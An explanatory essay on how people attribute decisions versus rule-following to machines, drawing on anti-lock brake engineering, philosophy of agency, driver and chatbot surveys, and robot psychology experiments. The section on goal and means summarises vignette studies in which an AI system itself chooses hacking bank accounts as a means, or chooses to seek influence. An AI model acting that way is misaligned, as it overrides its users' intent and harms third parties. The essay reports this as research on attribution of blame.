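# How ordinary users tell a machine that executes a rule from one that makes a decision

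## What separates executing a rule from making a decision

People commonly say that anti-lock brakes, which keep a car's wheels turning during hard braking, "worked" on an icy road, but that a chatbot "decided" to leave something out of its answer. Saying that the brakes worked treats them as executing a rule, meaning that someone fixed beforehand what the machine does in each situation. Saying that the chatbot decided credits it with a decision, which in the everyday sense means settling on one of several open options for a reason. Psychologists use the term "agency attribution" for the judgment that a thing plans, chooses or controls what it does, whether or not the judgment is true.

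The computer behind a chatbot follows instructions at every step, just as brakes do, so following instructions can't explain why people talk about the two differently. The difference lies in what the instructions are about, and you need to know something about how both work to see it.

### How anti-lock brakes work

A tyre grips the road best when it turns slightly more slowly than the car moves. Engineers express the gap as the slip ratio:

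slip ratio = (vehicle speed − wheel speed) ÷ vehicle speed

Wheel speed here means the speed of the tyre's outer edge, or the rate of rotation times the radius. (Sullivan, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Exploration-Exploitation Approach to Anti-lock Brake Systems*, reverse the sign of the ratio, so braking gives a negative number.) A freely rolling wheel has a slip of 0. A locked wheel, which slides without turning, has a slip of 1, and the US regulation on car brakes, eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, defines lockup as 100 percent slip. As slip increases from 0 to 1, grip rises and then falls. *Hybrid Rebeca* (2019), a paper on modelling machines that combine software with physical parts, puts the peak at a slip of around 0.2. A frightened driver who stamps on the pedal can push the wheels past that peak, which reduces grip and causes a skid.

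Antilock brakes prevent this with simple hardware. A toothed ring on the wheel spins past a magnetic pickup, which sends out electrical pulses at a rate proportional to the wheel's speed. The Federal Highway Administration's *Technician Guidelines for Antilock Braking Systems* (1998), a manual for truck mechanics, describes how an electronic control unit reads the pulses and, if they show a wheel about to lock, signals a valve to cut or hold the pressure on that wheel's brake. When the wheel picks up speed, the unit holds the pressure steady or lets it rise, then repeats the cycle. *Antilock Braking Systems* (1996), a fact sheet from the US road safety agency, gives a rate of up to 15 cycles a second. Car drivers feel the cycling as a pulsing pedal, and the agency warns them not to pump the brakes themselves, an old habit that defeats the system.

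For example, a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its controller releases the brake when slip exceeds 0.2. Under gentle braking, the edge of one wheel moves at 18 m/s. Slip is (20 − 18) ÷ 20 = 0.10, so the controller leaves the brake pressure unchanged. Then the driver stamps on the pedal and the wheel slows to 15 m/s. Slip is now (20 − 15) ÷ 20 = 0.25, so the valve lets pressure out. A fifteenth of a second and about 1.3 metres later, the car has slowed to 19.5 m/s and the wheel has recovered to 16.6 m/s. Slip is back to about 0.15, and the controller reapplies the brake.

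Production systems are more complicated than this. A wheel sensor doesn't directly measure the car's own speed, and *Rubber friction and tire dynamics* (2010) notes that most cars of the time used only how quickly the wheel's rotation changed. A repair manual on the website AutoRepairsHQ describes a controller that calculates a "dummy" vehicle speed and cuts the pressure when a wheel falls too far below it. The target isn't always 0.2, either. *Anti-lock Brake System for Integrated Electric Parking Brake Actuator* (2018) gives a working range of 0.1 to 0.3 for rear wheels and calculates the target as 0.05 times the road's peak friction coefficient, plus 0.13. This gives a target of 0.17 on a road with a coefficient of 0.8 and 0.14 on a slippery road with a coefficient of 0.2.

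All of these are rules about braking. Someone with the sensor readings and the engineers' documents could work out what the valve would do next. In *Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing* (2026), the logic for a racing car's brakes has just three states (hold, increase and reduce), and the conditions for moving between them include slip thresholds.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

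A chatbot runs on a language model, a system trained on text to produce likely continuations and then trained further to answer and act as its developer wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that such models learn from data "instead of relying on hand-written instructions". A model is a layered network of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes over billions or trillions of examples. Developers later reward outputs that people prefer and penalise ones that people don't, which shifts the weights again.

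The system produces an answer in a loop. Software splits the conversation into short pieces of text (tokens) and converts them into numbers. The network multiplies and adds these numbers layer by layer to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, often at random, weighted by those probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the loop again.

Suppose a user asks a language model to name a grey kitten. The model calculates a 30 percent chance for "Smoky" and 20 percent for "Ash", and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. A random draw then selects "Smoky". Every step follows a fixed instruction, and the same weights, text and draw would in principle give the same result again. But the engineers only wrote instructions to multiply, add, draw and repeat, not a rule such as "if the kitten is grey, answer Smoky". The developer influenced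 the odds through the choice of training text and the later rewards, but nobody chose the answer in advance.

The developer can't settle the question just by inspecting the weights either. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's researchers looked inside a Claude model as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found that the model had activated candidate rhymes, including "rabbit", before it began the second line, although they had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the internal pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the pattern for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green" that no longer rhymed. The method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. Still, these results make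 "it only predicts the next word" a poor description of how the model produced the line, even though it is true of the output step.

### What counts as a decision

Philosophers tend to define a decision more strictly than people do in everyday speech. In *Conceptualizing Automated Decision-Making in Organizational Contexts*, the philosopher Anna Katharina Boos (2024) sets out the standard account, in which deciding requires choosing among at least two options and intending to carry out the chosen one. She draws on Alfred Mele, who calls deciding a "momentary mental action of intention formation". A psychiatrist who concludes that a prisoner poses little risk has formed a view of the facts, while the judge who commits to granting parole has made a practical decision.

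Boos argues that algorithms fail this test for two reasons. First, an algorithm's output follows from its instructions and input, so it can't exercise discretion and do otherwise. She extends this point to machine learning because an algorithm also governs the learning. Second, intentions are mental states with content, and it is highly questionable whether software has any.

The argument from fixed instructions looks like the weaker of the two. If a fixed process rules out choice, that casts doubt on human choice too, supposing that physical law governs brains. Many philosophers think people choose all the same. Adding randomness doesn't help the machine's case, since a coin toss settles a matter without a reason. The argument from intentions depends instead on whether having an intention requires an inner life or only behaviour organised in the right way. Boos acknowledges that a functionalist,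 who defines mental states by what they do, could count algorithms as deciders. She avoids the question by proposing that organisations use algorithms to solve decision problems and that the organisation makes the decision.

### Three ways of predicting a machine

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) makes the best-known case for the functionalist side, starting with three ways people predict what things will do. From the physical stance, a person predicts from a thing's material make-up and the laws of nature, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the design stance, a person predicts from what the thing was built to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though this stops working if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium. From the intentional stance, a person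 treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. People play against a chess computer this way, reasoning that it won't take the knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook.

"It follows rules" and "it decides" can both be true of a chess computer because they describe the same event at different levels. An engineer with the program and enough patience could derive the move line by line. An opponent doesn't need that derivation and can predict the move well from the machine's apparent aims.

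Engineers switch easily between describing a rule and describing a decision. *Hybrid Rebeca* states the 0.2 threshold and later says that the wheel controller "decides to apply the brake". So the word "decides" alone proves little about what a speaker believes.

Dennett comes close to saying that every machine is a decider if someone chooses to see it that way. He extends the strategy to thermostats, and he holds that anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks this goes too far and proposes what he calls the unity condition. Under this condition, talk of beliefs and wants is justified only if it groups together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. An animal that finds food in many ways, prompted by many different sights and smells, meets the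 condition, because "it will go after that rabbit somehow" is a useful prediction that no single reflex could supply. A sea creature that waves its tentacles whenever it meets one particular chemical does not, because one kind of stimulus leads to one kind of movement and nothing more needs explaining.

Anti-lock brakes fail that test. The controller lowers brake pressure when wheel slip is high, and adding that it "wants" the wheel to turn predicts nothing new. An AI agent, meaning a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can pursue a task over many steps, does much better. Told to buy a train ticket, it may fill in a form, try another seller when the form breaks, or write to the user for a card number. Each of these actions tends to get the ticket bought. That gives people a decent reason to talk about what the agent is trying to do, though it doesn't settle whether the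 agent has an inner life. How well a system meets the test is a matter of degree, as Bennett says of his condition generally.

### Goal, means and timing

Users have views about who decided what, and these views are easier to compare across machines than the results of philosophical tests, which users rarely run. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) sort AI systems by who chose the goal and who chose the means. They used vignette experiments, in which people read and judge short invented cases that differ in one or more features. In the low-agency version, a user tells an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts. In the medium version, the user asks only for money, and the system chooses hacking as the means. In the high version, the system also chooses the goal, after inferring that money would increase its influence.

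Their scheme leaves out timing, which matters for any machine that runs unattended. A person may have decided what a machine will do but not when it will do it. Three questions therefore cover most cases.

| Machine | Who fixed the goal? | Who fixed the means? | Who fixed when to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The householder, by setting a temperature | The manufacturer: boiler on, boiler off | The manufacturer, by writing the trigger |
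| Anti-lock brakes | Engineers: keep the wheels from locking | Engineers: release, hold, reapply | Engineers, by setting thresholds; the driver has to be braking |
| Driverless car | The passenger names a destination; the company sets standards for the driving | The company in part (stop at red lights); the software settles lane, speed and gaps | Largely left to the software: when to merge, yield or brake |
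| AI agent | The user, often in a sentence or two | Largely left to the model: which tools, which websites, in what order | The user starts the task; the model settles most of the timing after that |

A machine's discretion is whatever people left for it to decide. The thermostat and the brakes have almost none. On air-braked trucks, according to the Federal Highway Administration's manual, the system cannot apply the brakes by itself or raise the pressure above what the driver applied. The driverless car and the agent have a good deal of discretion, though an instruction such as "ask me before you pay" takes back some of the agent's discretion over timing.

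The line between executing a rule and making a decision can be unclear even within one kind of machine. Sullivan and colleagues designed an anti-lock controller that estimates the road surface as the car brakes, predicts the results of possible braking actions and picks the one that scores best on a formula. In simulation, it cut stopping time by up to 15 percent against the methods they compared it with. The engineers set the goal and the formula but not the braking force for each situation, so the controller has a little discretion over how to reach the goal. A driver would probably notice only that the car stopped sooner.

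### Measuring what people attribute

What people attribute to a machine is separate from what the machine is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or agency people ascribe to them. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) calls the intentional stance a harmless shortcut with thermostats but a source of real confusion with language models, whose outputs are good enough to sustain the impression that they have intentions. Dennett would resist drawing the line there. Psychologists can measure what people attribute to a machine without settling that disagreement, but a high score for agency is not evidence that the machine has any.

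Much later work borrows its scale from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. More than 2,000 people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot. They saw two at a time and judged which was more capable of things like feeling pain or making plans. The 18 capacities in the survey fell into two groups. Experience covers feelings such as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. Agency covers planning and acting, and includes self-control, memory, thought and a sense of right and wrong. The robot scored near the bottom on experience and around the middle on agency. Agency in this sense is broader than choosing, so someone could rate a chatbot higher on agency because of its memory without thinking that it chose anything.

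Other researchers ask people about particular acts. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, showed 90 university students captioned pictures of "Ellis" mopping a floor, burning a cake or lying about who cooked dinner. Ellis was a person for 47 students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The students rated how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was, and the two groups gave largely similar ratings. Carro and Lagnado instead had participants rate each party in their hacking story from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and foreseeability, and also asked how likely the harm would have been without that party. Those ratings measure the consequences of seeing a machine as an agent more than the perception itself.

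None of these scales shows whether participants mean their answers literally. Thellman and colleagues illustrate the problem with Donald Duck. A viewer understands that he is angry with the chipmunks stealing his pancakes, but doesn't believe that he exists.

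## What users believe happens inside brakes, cars and chatbots

Most people never read a machine's instructions, so they infer how it works from what they see, hear and feel. Researchers call these informal explanations folk theories. A folk theory can be wrong about the mechanism and still predict the machine's behavior well enough to be useful.

The idea caught on in computing research in the mid-2010s, when researchers asked social media users why some posts appeared in their news feeds and others didn't. Users had theories, often technically wrong, and acted on them. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026) reviews this work, including a 2020 study of Spotify listeners by Siles and colleagues. Some of those listeners thought of the recommendation software as a social being that watched them, and others as a machine they could train.

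### What drivers believed about anti-lock brakes

In the 1990s the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was puzzled that anti-lock brakes did well on test tracks, yet cars that had them weren't much safer overall. Fatal crashes between vehicles on wet roads had fallen by 24 percent, but fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road had risen by 28 percent. One possible explanation was that drivers misunderstood the brakes. In early 1999 interviewers asked 3,584 American drivers about them by telephone, and *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 2* (Mazzae, Garrott and Snyder, 2001) reported the answers.

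Some 87 percent had heard of anti-lock brakes. Far fewer knew what the brakes did.

| Question | Correct answer | Gave it | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the system come on? | When it senses the wheels starting to skid | 31% | When the driver presses hard (22%) |
| How do you stop soonest on a smooth, dry road? | Press as hard as you can | 28% | Press lightly (48%) |
| What does a vibrating pedal mean? | The system is working normally | 34% | Something is wrong (46%) |
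| What does a clicking noise mean in severe braking? | The system is active | 20% | The brakes are malfunctioning (43%) |

A driver could understandably mistake a pulsing pedal for a fault. Ordinary brakes push back steadily, and when they shake, a warped disc is a likely cause. A driver who learned this on an older car could wrongly apply it to anti-lock brakes, which pulse in normal operation. In some cars of the time, the pedal also dropped when the anti-lock system came on. When asked, 45 percent of drivers said they would pump the pedal if it fell to the floor, which is sensible if ordinary brakes are failing.

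Old habits don't fully explain the mistake. Asked how to stop soonest, 16 percent said to pump the pedal, but the share was 27 percent among drivers under 26 and only 8 percent among those over 60, who had spent the most years with ordinary brakes. People who owned anti-lock brakes made the mistake too. Mazzae and colleagues cite a Canadian telephone survey by Collard and Mortimer (1998) of 1,392 people whose vehicles all had the system. About 18 percent thought pumping was correct, and close to 40 percent thought the system's purpose was to stop the car faster, to prevent all skids, or both.

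Partial knowledge could also mislead drivers. The American interviewers asked a sort of trick question about a steering wheel that shakes during severe braking, which is a sign of warped discs and unrelated to the anti-lock system. Drivers earning over $75,000 were the income group most likely to know that a vibrating pedal was normal (49 percent), but also the most likely to blame the anti-lock system for the shaking wheel (24 percent, against 9 percent of those earning under $30,000). Perhaps some of them had learned that shaking means anti-lock brakes and applied this to the wheel as well as the pedal.

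Of the drivers who believed their system had ever come on, 16 percent said it did so daily or almost daily. Among those over 60, the figure was 30 percent. This is odd because few people come close to locking their wheels every day. It is more likely that these drivers thought the system took part in ordinary braking, as 21 percent of the whole sample did.

The interviewers never asked whether the brakes decide anything, so the survey can't rule out that some drivers think they do. But the mistakes it recorded were about which rule the brakes follow. A driver who thinks the system comes on at every touch of the pedal still has a rule in mind, but with the wrong trigger.

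### Whether instruction changed how people braked

Wrong beliefs about brakes matter most if drivers act on them in an emergency, and the telephone survey suggested that they might. Asked what they would do if the pedal began to vibrate during a stop, 30 percent of drivers said they would keep the same pressure and 12 percent said they would press harder, both of which let the anti-lock system work. About half gave some other answer. Of the drivers asked whether the pedal had ever startled them in a car with anti-lock brakes, 38 percent said yes, and 45 percent of those said they had taken their foot off it.

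The agency also watched what people did. For *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 5.2/5.3*, Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues (2003) recruited 245 drivers who said they had never set off anti-lock brakes, and told them the study was about how people normally drive. The drivers went round a test track in Ohio, past an intersection where other cars were waiting. On a later lap, a polystyrene cutout with a life-size photograph of a car on it moved out from the right and blocked half the lane, giving the driver at most three seconds to react. 192 people drove at 45 miles per hour on dry pavement, and 53 drove at 35 on a slippery wet surface.

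The researchers varied whether the anti-lock brakes worked, how strongly the pedal pulsed and what drivers knew about the system. They switched the system off in some cars. The pedal pulsed lightly in one model, a Chevrolet Lumina, and heavily in the other, a Ford Taurus. Half of the drivers with working anti-lock brakes first watched a manufacturer's video for new owners about what the system does and how to use it.

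The video had little effect on braking. On dry pavement, drivers who had seen it held the pedal down for an average of 2.46 seconds, against 1.93 seconds for those who hadn't. On wet pavement, where nearly everyone activated the system, the averages were almost the same (2.09 and 2.06 seconds). A better understanding of the pulsing pedal probably doesn't explain the dry result, because only about a third of those drivers braked hard enough to feel it pulse. Mazzae and colleagues also warn that their measure of pedal time was unreliable, and they made so many comparisons that a few differences would turn up by chance.

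The video didn't reduce crashes either. On dry pavement, 39 percent of the drivers who had watched it hit the cutout, compared with 36 percent of those who hadn't. On wet pavement, the figures were 67 and 50 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. The type of brakes mattered much more. On the wet surface, all 17 drivers without anti-lock brakes crashed, compared with 58 percent of those with them. The strength of the pulse had no consistent effect, since the heavily pulsing car crashed more often on dry pavement and less often on wet.

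The researchers checked the video recordings for drivers who pumped the anti-lock brakes or lifted a foot because the pedal pulsed. They found none, whether or not the drivers had seen the instructions, so the instructions had no such mistakes to reduce. The system came on for 76 drivers, so the study could have missed a mistake that a few percent of drivers make, but a common one would have shown up.

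People's driving on the track looked much better than their answers on the telephone because drivers on the track had hardly any time to consult a theory of what the pedal was doing. Most of them said afterwards that they had reacted out of fear or an overwhelming wish to avoid the collision, and fewer than one in ten credited training or experience. Folk theories probably matter more for slower choices, such as whether to take a car with a shaking pedal to a garage or how closely to follow the car in front. In the telephone survey, 16 percent of respondents thought anti-lock brakes let them follow more closely.

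### What drivers believe about cars that steer themselves

Drivers of partly automated cars have more time to form theories about how the car works, and more behaviour to explain. Perry and Ammari interviewed 16 Americans who owned cars that could steer and control their own speed while the driver stayed ready to take over. Twelve of the cars were Teslas. The interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes and focused on moments when the car did something unexpected.

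Some theories were about how much the car could take in. One driver thought it stopped in cities because it sensed too many people and vehicles at once. After driving across Montana and North Dakota, another thought that without enough input the car "just can't keep going". Other theories were about what the car could recognise. One driver had seen his car swerve around a deer but drive straight through large boxes and potholes. Another concluded that his car wouldn't avoid anything that didn't look like a cone.

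Drivers used these theories to decide when to take over. One kept the automation off along busy boardwalks. Another had driven through a construction site where the painted lane line ran under a concrete barrier, and he advised grabbing the wheel as soon as you see that. This was good advice, and he didn't need to know anything about neural networks to come up with it.

The drivers often talked as if the car had a mind. One said that at complicated junctions it would be "trying to figure out which way to go" and would sometimes commit to the wrong road. But he blamed its hesitation at left turns on precautions its engineers had put in, which he wanted relaxed. In Dennett's terms, he took the intentional stance to describe what the car was doing and the design stance to explain why. He doesn't seem to have felt any conflict between the two.

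Perry and Ammari treat words such as "see" and "figure out" as human qualities projected onto a machine. That seems hasty for "see", since a driver who said that his car braked at the crest of a hill because it couldn't see the road beyond was giving a fair account of a camera's limits. In one case the researchers project human qualities themselves. A driver described only how his car moved, saying that it "would get jerky on traffic circles", but they take this to suggest that the system experienced confusion or indecision.

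Drivers sometimes couldn't explain what their car did. Several had experienced "phantom braking", when the car slows sharply for no visible reason. One suspected shadows from overpasses, and another wondered whether the camera had mistaken something for a hole, but they had no good way to find out. Only one of the 16 drivers shared her Tesla's data logs with the researchers. She could get them because California law let her request them, and she hadn't looked at them before.

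A sample of 16 owners, 13 of them men, can show what kinds of theory exist but not how common each one is. The researchers recruited partly through social media and at charging stations, so the participants were probably more interested in the technology than most.

### How people described a contact-tracing app

A study with a larger sample looked at a much simpler system, the NHS COVID-19 app, which launched in England and Wales in September 2020. The app recorded other users' phones that came near. If one of those users later reported a positive test, the app could send people who had been close by an alert to isolate. Heaton, Nichele and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App*, analysed 118,316 tweets from the 11 months after its launch to see whether people wrote about the app as something that acts.

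Heaton and colleagues mainly looked at the verbs next to the word "app". In about 97 percent of 14,245 cases, Twitter users described the app as doing something, such as when it "told" people to isolate, "allowed" them to enter only one postcode, or "thought" they were still at home when they had gone out. After setting aside roughly a hundred weaker cases, the researchers concluded that users presented the app as a "social actor" about 96 percent of the time.

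This is mostly evidence about English grammar rather than about whether people see agency in a simple program. Of those cases, 49 percent were about the app working or failing to work. "The app doesn't work" has an active verb, but so does "the brakes worked", so this method would also count anti-lock brakes as social actors. English speakers put most things in the subject position, and the researchers didn't compare these tweets with tweets about kettles or thermometers to establish an ordinary rate.

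In the first month, the app was the subject of an active verb 3,700 times. The verb was "work" in 108 of these cases and "think" in only 32, less than 1 percent. Over the whole period, about 24 percent of the "social actor" cases involved the app instructing people or giving them permission, the two themes closest to exercising authority. Even these are ambiguous, since a person can say that a sign tells them to stop without thinking the sign has a view. One user wrote that the app "has decided to turn off contact tracing", but the researchers describe that tweet as a joke.

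### What people think ChatGPT does with a question

In a poll, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked people directly what ChatGPT does when someone types in a question. The largest group, 45 percent, said it looks up an exact answer, and 21 percent said it follows a script. Only 28 percent chose the answer the pollsters scored as correct, that it predicts words. The remaining 6 percent thought a human writes the reply.

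Regular users did no better, at 27 percent. This makes some sense, because using a machine mostly teaches people what its signals mean. In a German survey of 70 taxi drivers that Mazzae and colleagues summarise, 70 percent knew that a pulsating pedal meant the anti-lock brakes were responding, but only 23 percent knew that the main benefit was being able to steer while braking hard. Similarly, someone can become very good at getting useful answers from a chatbot without learning where those answers come from.

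The scoring is somewhat questionable. "Predicts words" is the best of the four options, but the rhyming-couplet experiments showed that it is incomplete. "Looks up" isn't always wrong, because current chatbots often search the web before they answer and show the user that they are doing so. A person who has watched ChatGPT list the pages it used has a reason to say that it looks things up, but would be mistaken to think that it then returns an exact answer that already existed.

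Fixed options can also produce beliefs that people didn't have before the question. The four shares add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for "don't know". In the brake survey, which recorded that answer, 20 percent didn't know what a vibrating pedal meant and 32 percent didn't know what a pedal pushing back meant. People are unlikely to be surer about language models than about brakes. With four options, someone choosing at random would also be right 25 percent of the time, so a score of 28 percent doesn't show that 28 percent understood. The answers weren't all random, since far more people chose the option about looking up answers than the one about a human writer. But the 45 percent who chose looking up probably include many who had never thought about it and picked what sounded most like a computer.

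A better poll would ask people what they expect to happen, which requires no technical vocabulary. It could ask whether two people who type the same question will get the same words, and whether ChatGPT could recommend a book that doesn't exist. Someone who really believes in stored answers should say yes to the first and no to the second.

### Two opposite errors

People can misjudge these machines in two directions. One is to think the system retrieved a stored answer when it generated a new one. About two-thirds of those polled chose the options that ChatGPT looks up answers or follows a script, either of which would mean that it executes rules and that someone fixed its answers beforehand. A person who believes this will take a false answer for a bad database entry and may expect the company to find and correct it, but no such entry exists. An invented book title will make even less sense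 to them, since nobody would have put it there.

The opposite error is to see a choice where a measurement crossed a threshold. In July 2021, as the British government lifted restrictions, many Twitter users shared a headline announcing that the country's leaders were hailing a return to normal and "Their Phone App Disagrees". Infections had risen, and the same kind of contact was setting off more alerts. The headline was presumably a joke, but anyone who took it literally would have thought the app had formed its own view of the policy. Some users understood that it hadn't, and replied that the app was only doing its job.

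The tweets record how people talk, while the poll records what they say about a mechanism, so this evidence doesn't show that people have things backwards by treating a simple app as an agent and a language model as a lookup system. The same person could easily complain that ChatGPT "decided" to ignore half of a question and then tell a pollster that it looks up its answers. Of these studies, only the car interviews captured both from the same people. The driver who described the car as "trying to figure out" the junction also thought that its engineers had made it too cautious.

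## Behaviour that makes a machine appear to choose

The driver who thought his car was "trying to figure out" a junction had watched it hesitate and then commit to a road, whereas anti-lock brakes give a driver far less to watch. Since the 1940s, psychologists have varied what people see an object do to find out which kinds of behaviour make it look like an agent. It is often hard to tell from their experiments whether people believed what they said about the object or just found the words convenient.

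### Movement that starts by itself

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. They showed it twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The other 33 described living things, usually people, but birds in two cases. In a typical version, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight.

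This effect is about as large as it could be, but its cause is unclear. The shapes in Heider and Simmel's film start moving without a push, but they also chase each other and fight, and nobody saw a less eventful film for comparison. It is also unclear what the women believed. One wrote of "Lovers in the two-dimensional world, no doubt", and she was plainly enjoying herself. Heider and Simmel use words like "fight" and "chases" in their own summary because a purely geometrical one would have been too hard to follow. When they told a second group of 36 women to treat the shapes as people, 35 called the large triangle aggressive or similar, which shows how closely viewers agree about a character when told to look for one.

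Lopez-Mobilia (2015), in *Children’s Psychological and Moral Attributions to a Humanoid Robot*, came closer to isolating self-started movement. He had 67 children, aged five or seven, watch a small humanoid robot called Robbie stand up, stretch, walk towards them, wave and sit down. For about half of them, an adult held a controller connected to the robot by a cable and said things like "I'm making Robbie stand up". The others saw no controller, and the adult only remarked that Robbie was standing up. The children then rated, from 0 ("no, not at all") to 3 ("yes, a lot"), whether Robbie could think, do things on purpose, feel happy or sad, and feel a poke. They answered again after the robot knocked over a tower of blocks, and Lopez-Mobilia averaged the two sets of ratings.

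Robbie scored 1.54 when he seemed to move by himself and 0.97 when the adult seemed to control him, a fairly large gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. (The dissertation prints a partial eta squared of .78, which would be an enormous effect, but the F value beside it implies about .18.) Robbie made the same movements both times, so the difference came from who seemed to start them. When the adult seemed to be in control, the adult used the cable and visibly determined when Robbie would act.

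These ratings are better evidence of belief than the stories about triangles, because the children had to say directly whether the robot could think. But 1.54 is only halfway between "no, not much" and "yes, a little". Almost all the children also knew that someone had built Robbie, and hardly any thought he ate or grew. Age made more difference than the cable, with five-year-olds averaging 1.64 and seven-year-olds 0.84. The cue may well have less effect on adults.

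### Keeping to a goal when something is in the way

An alarm clock starts by itself, but nobody thinks it chose to. Jonathan Bennett's test for talk of wants and beliefs requires different movements that serve the same end. In a simple case from Heider and Simmel's 1944 film, a large triangle moves around inside a closed rectangle without getting out. All 33 women who saw living things wrote that it was trying to escape, and the woman who kept to geometry wrote that it broke through the sides after "finding no opening".

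Babies seem to understand obstacles too. In a 2007 experiment by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, which Lopez-Mobilia describes, infants of six and ten months watched a shape with eyes fail to climb a hill. A second shape pushed it up and a third pushed it down. Given the choice afterwards, the infants reliably reached for the shape that had helped. This preference makes little sense unless they saw the climb as an attempt to reach the top.

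Obstacles can change what adults report seeing. McDonough and Bach (2023), in *Expectations of efficient actions bias social perception*, asked people to judge the path of a reaching movement. People reported a straight reach as higher when there was something to reach over than when the way was clear. They reported an unnecessarily high reach over empty space as lower than it was. In both cases, their judgements moved towards the path an efficient person would have taken. Nobody asked them to describe the reach in terms of wants or intentions, so the effect is more than a choice of words.

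They were judging human reaches, though, and people may not extend the same expectation to a machine. A brain-scanning study by Gazzola and colleagues (2007), also in Lopez-Mobilia's review, provides some evidence that they might. People watched a human hand or an industrial robot hand do simple tasks such as putting a lid on a jar. Brain regions associated with understanding other people's actions responded to both hands, especially when the action had a goal. But this response doesn't mean that people believed the robot hand wanted to close the jar.

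### Unpredictability

A machine can also look more like an agent when people don't know what it will do next. In a series of studies summarised by Lopez-Mobilia, Adam Waytz and colleagues (2010) led adults to think of computers or gadgets as unpredictable and then asked them to rate the devices. These adults were more likely to credit a device with intentions, free will, consciousness and "a mind of its own".

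*Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a chapter by one of the psychologists behind this work, attributes the effect to effectance motivation, the desire to predict, understand and control one's surroundings. People have spent their lives explaining other people's behaviour, so they readily use a mind to explain a device that otherwise makes no sense. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) cites studies in which people who wanted more control also attributed more mind to God and to other people.

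Idiom could explain part of the result, since English speakers often say that a faulty printer has a mind of its own without meaning it literally. The ratings of free will and consciousness are harder to explain this way.

Still, unpredictability doesn't always make people think of minds. The car owners who puzzled over phantom braking knew that their cars had cameras, so they had a mechanical explanation available. *Seeing Minds in Others* (Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese, 2016) cites research consistent with this, in which people explained behaviour by intentions when they were uncertain and had no better explanation, for example because they knew little about computers. Many chatbot users are in that position, since the same question can get different answers and they don't know how the software produces them.

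### Breaking the rules of a game

*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 80 people each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot, which an experimenter operated from outside the room. Twice in the middle ten rounds, the robot did something unusual after losing. With 20 players, it changed its hand to the winning gesture and announced "Yes, I win!" With the others, it swore, insulted the player or, in the control group, stretched its hand.

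Players spoke about 35 percent of all their words in the two rounds where the robot cheated, compared with 7 percent in the rounds where it stretched its hand. Afterwards they answered written questions about the robot. Two coders, who didn't know which robot each person had played, checked the answers for descriptions of the robot as an agent, such as "cute and full of tricks". Players gave significantly more of these descriptions for the cheating robot than for the hand-stretching one.

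Yasuda and colleagues suggest that there is something particular about cheating, but their comparison doesn't establish this, because the cheating robot did not score significantly higher than the robots that swore or insulted people. Another limitation is that their coders measured vocabulary. A player who calls a robot "tricky" may believe it planned the trick, or may just be telling the story in the natural way.

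There is a good reason why rule-breaking might matter. The paper borrows an example from Korman and colleagues about a man with an empty container. If he puts it in the bin, the rule explains what he did. If he drops it in the street, people look for an explanation in him, perhaps that he is lazy. In the same way, a robot that plays by the rules could simply be executing them, but a robot that breaks them seems to have settled on something itself. (Of course, a programmer could have written the cheating into it, and in this case an experimenter was working the hand.)

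Two earlier experiments, which Yasuda and colleagues also describe, suggest that people pay more attention to the purpose of the cheating. Litoiu and colleagues (2015) had a robot cheat to win, lose or tie, and people saw it as more of an agent only when it cheated to win. Short and colleagues (2010) found that changing the gesture had a stronger effect than falsely announcing a win. A robot that changes its gesture to win appears to be pursuing a goal, but it also takes the round from the player. People tend to attribute bad outcomes to an agent, so these experiments can't fully separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the harm.

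In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) showed 179 people videos of a game of Battleship in which one player was either a man or a robot. Each person saw this player win once honestly and once by moving a ship out of the line of fire, and rated the player's intentionality on a seven-point scale. Cheating raised the man's rating from 5.02 to 5.81 and the robot's from 4.91 to 5.29. The robot's increase was about half the man's, but the difference between the increases was not statistically significant (p = .09).

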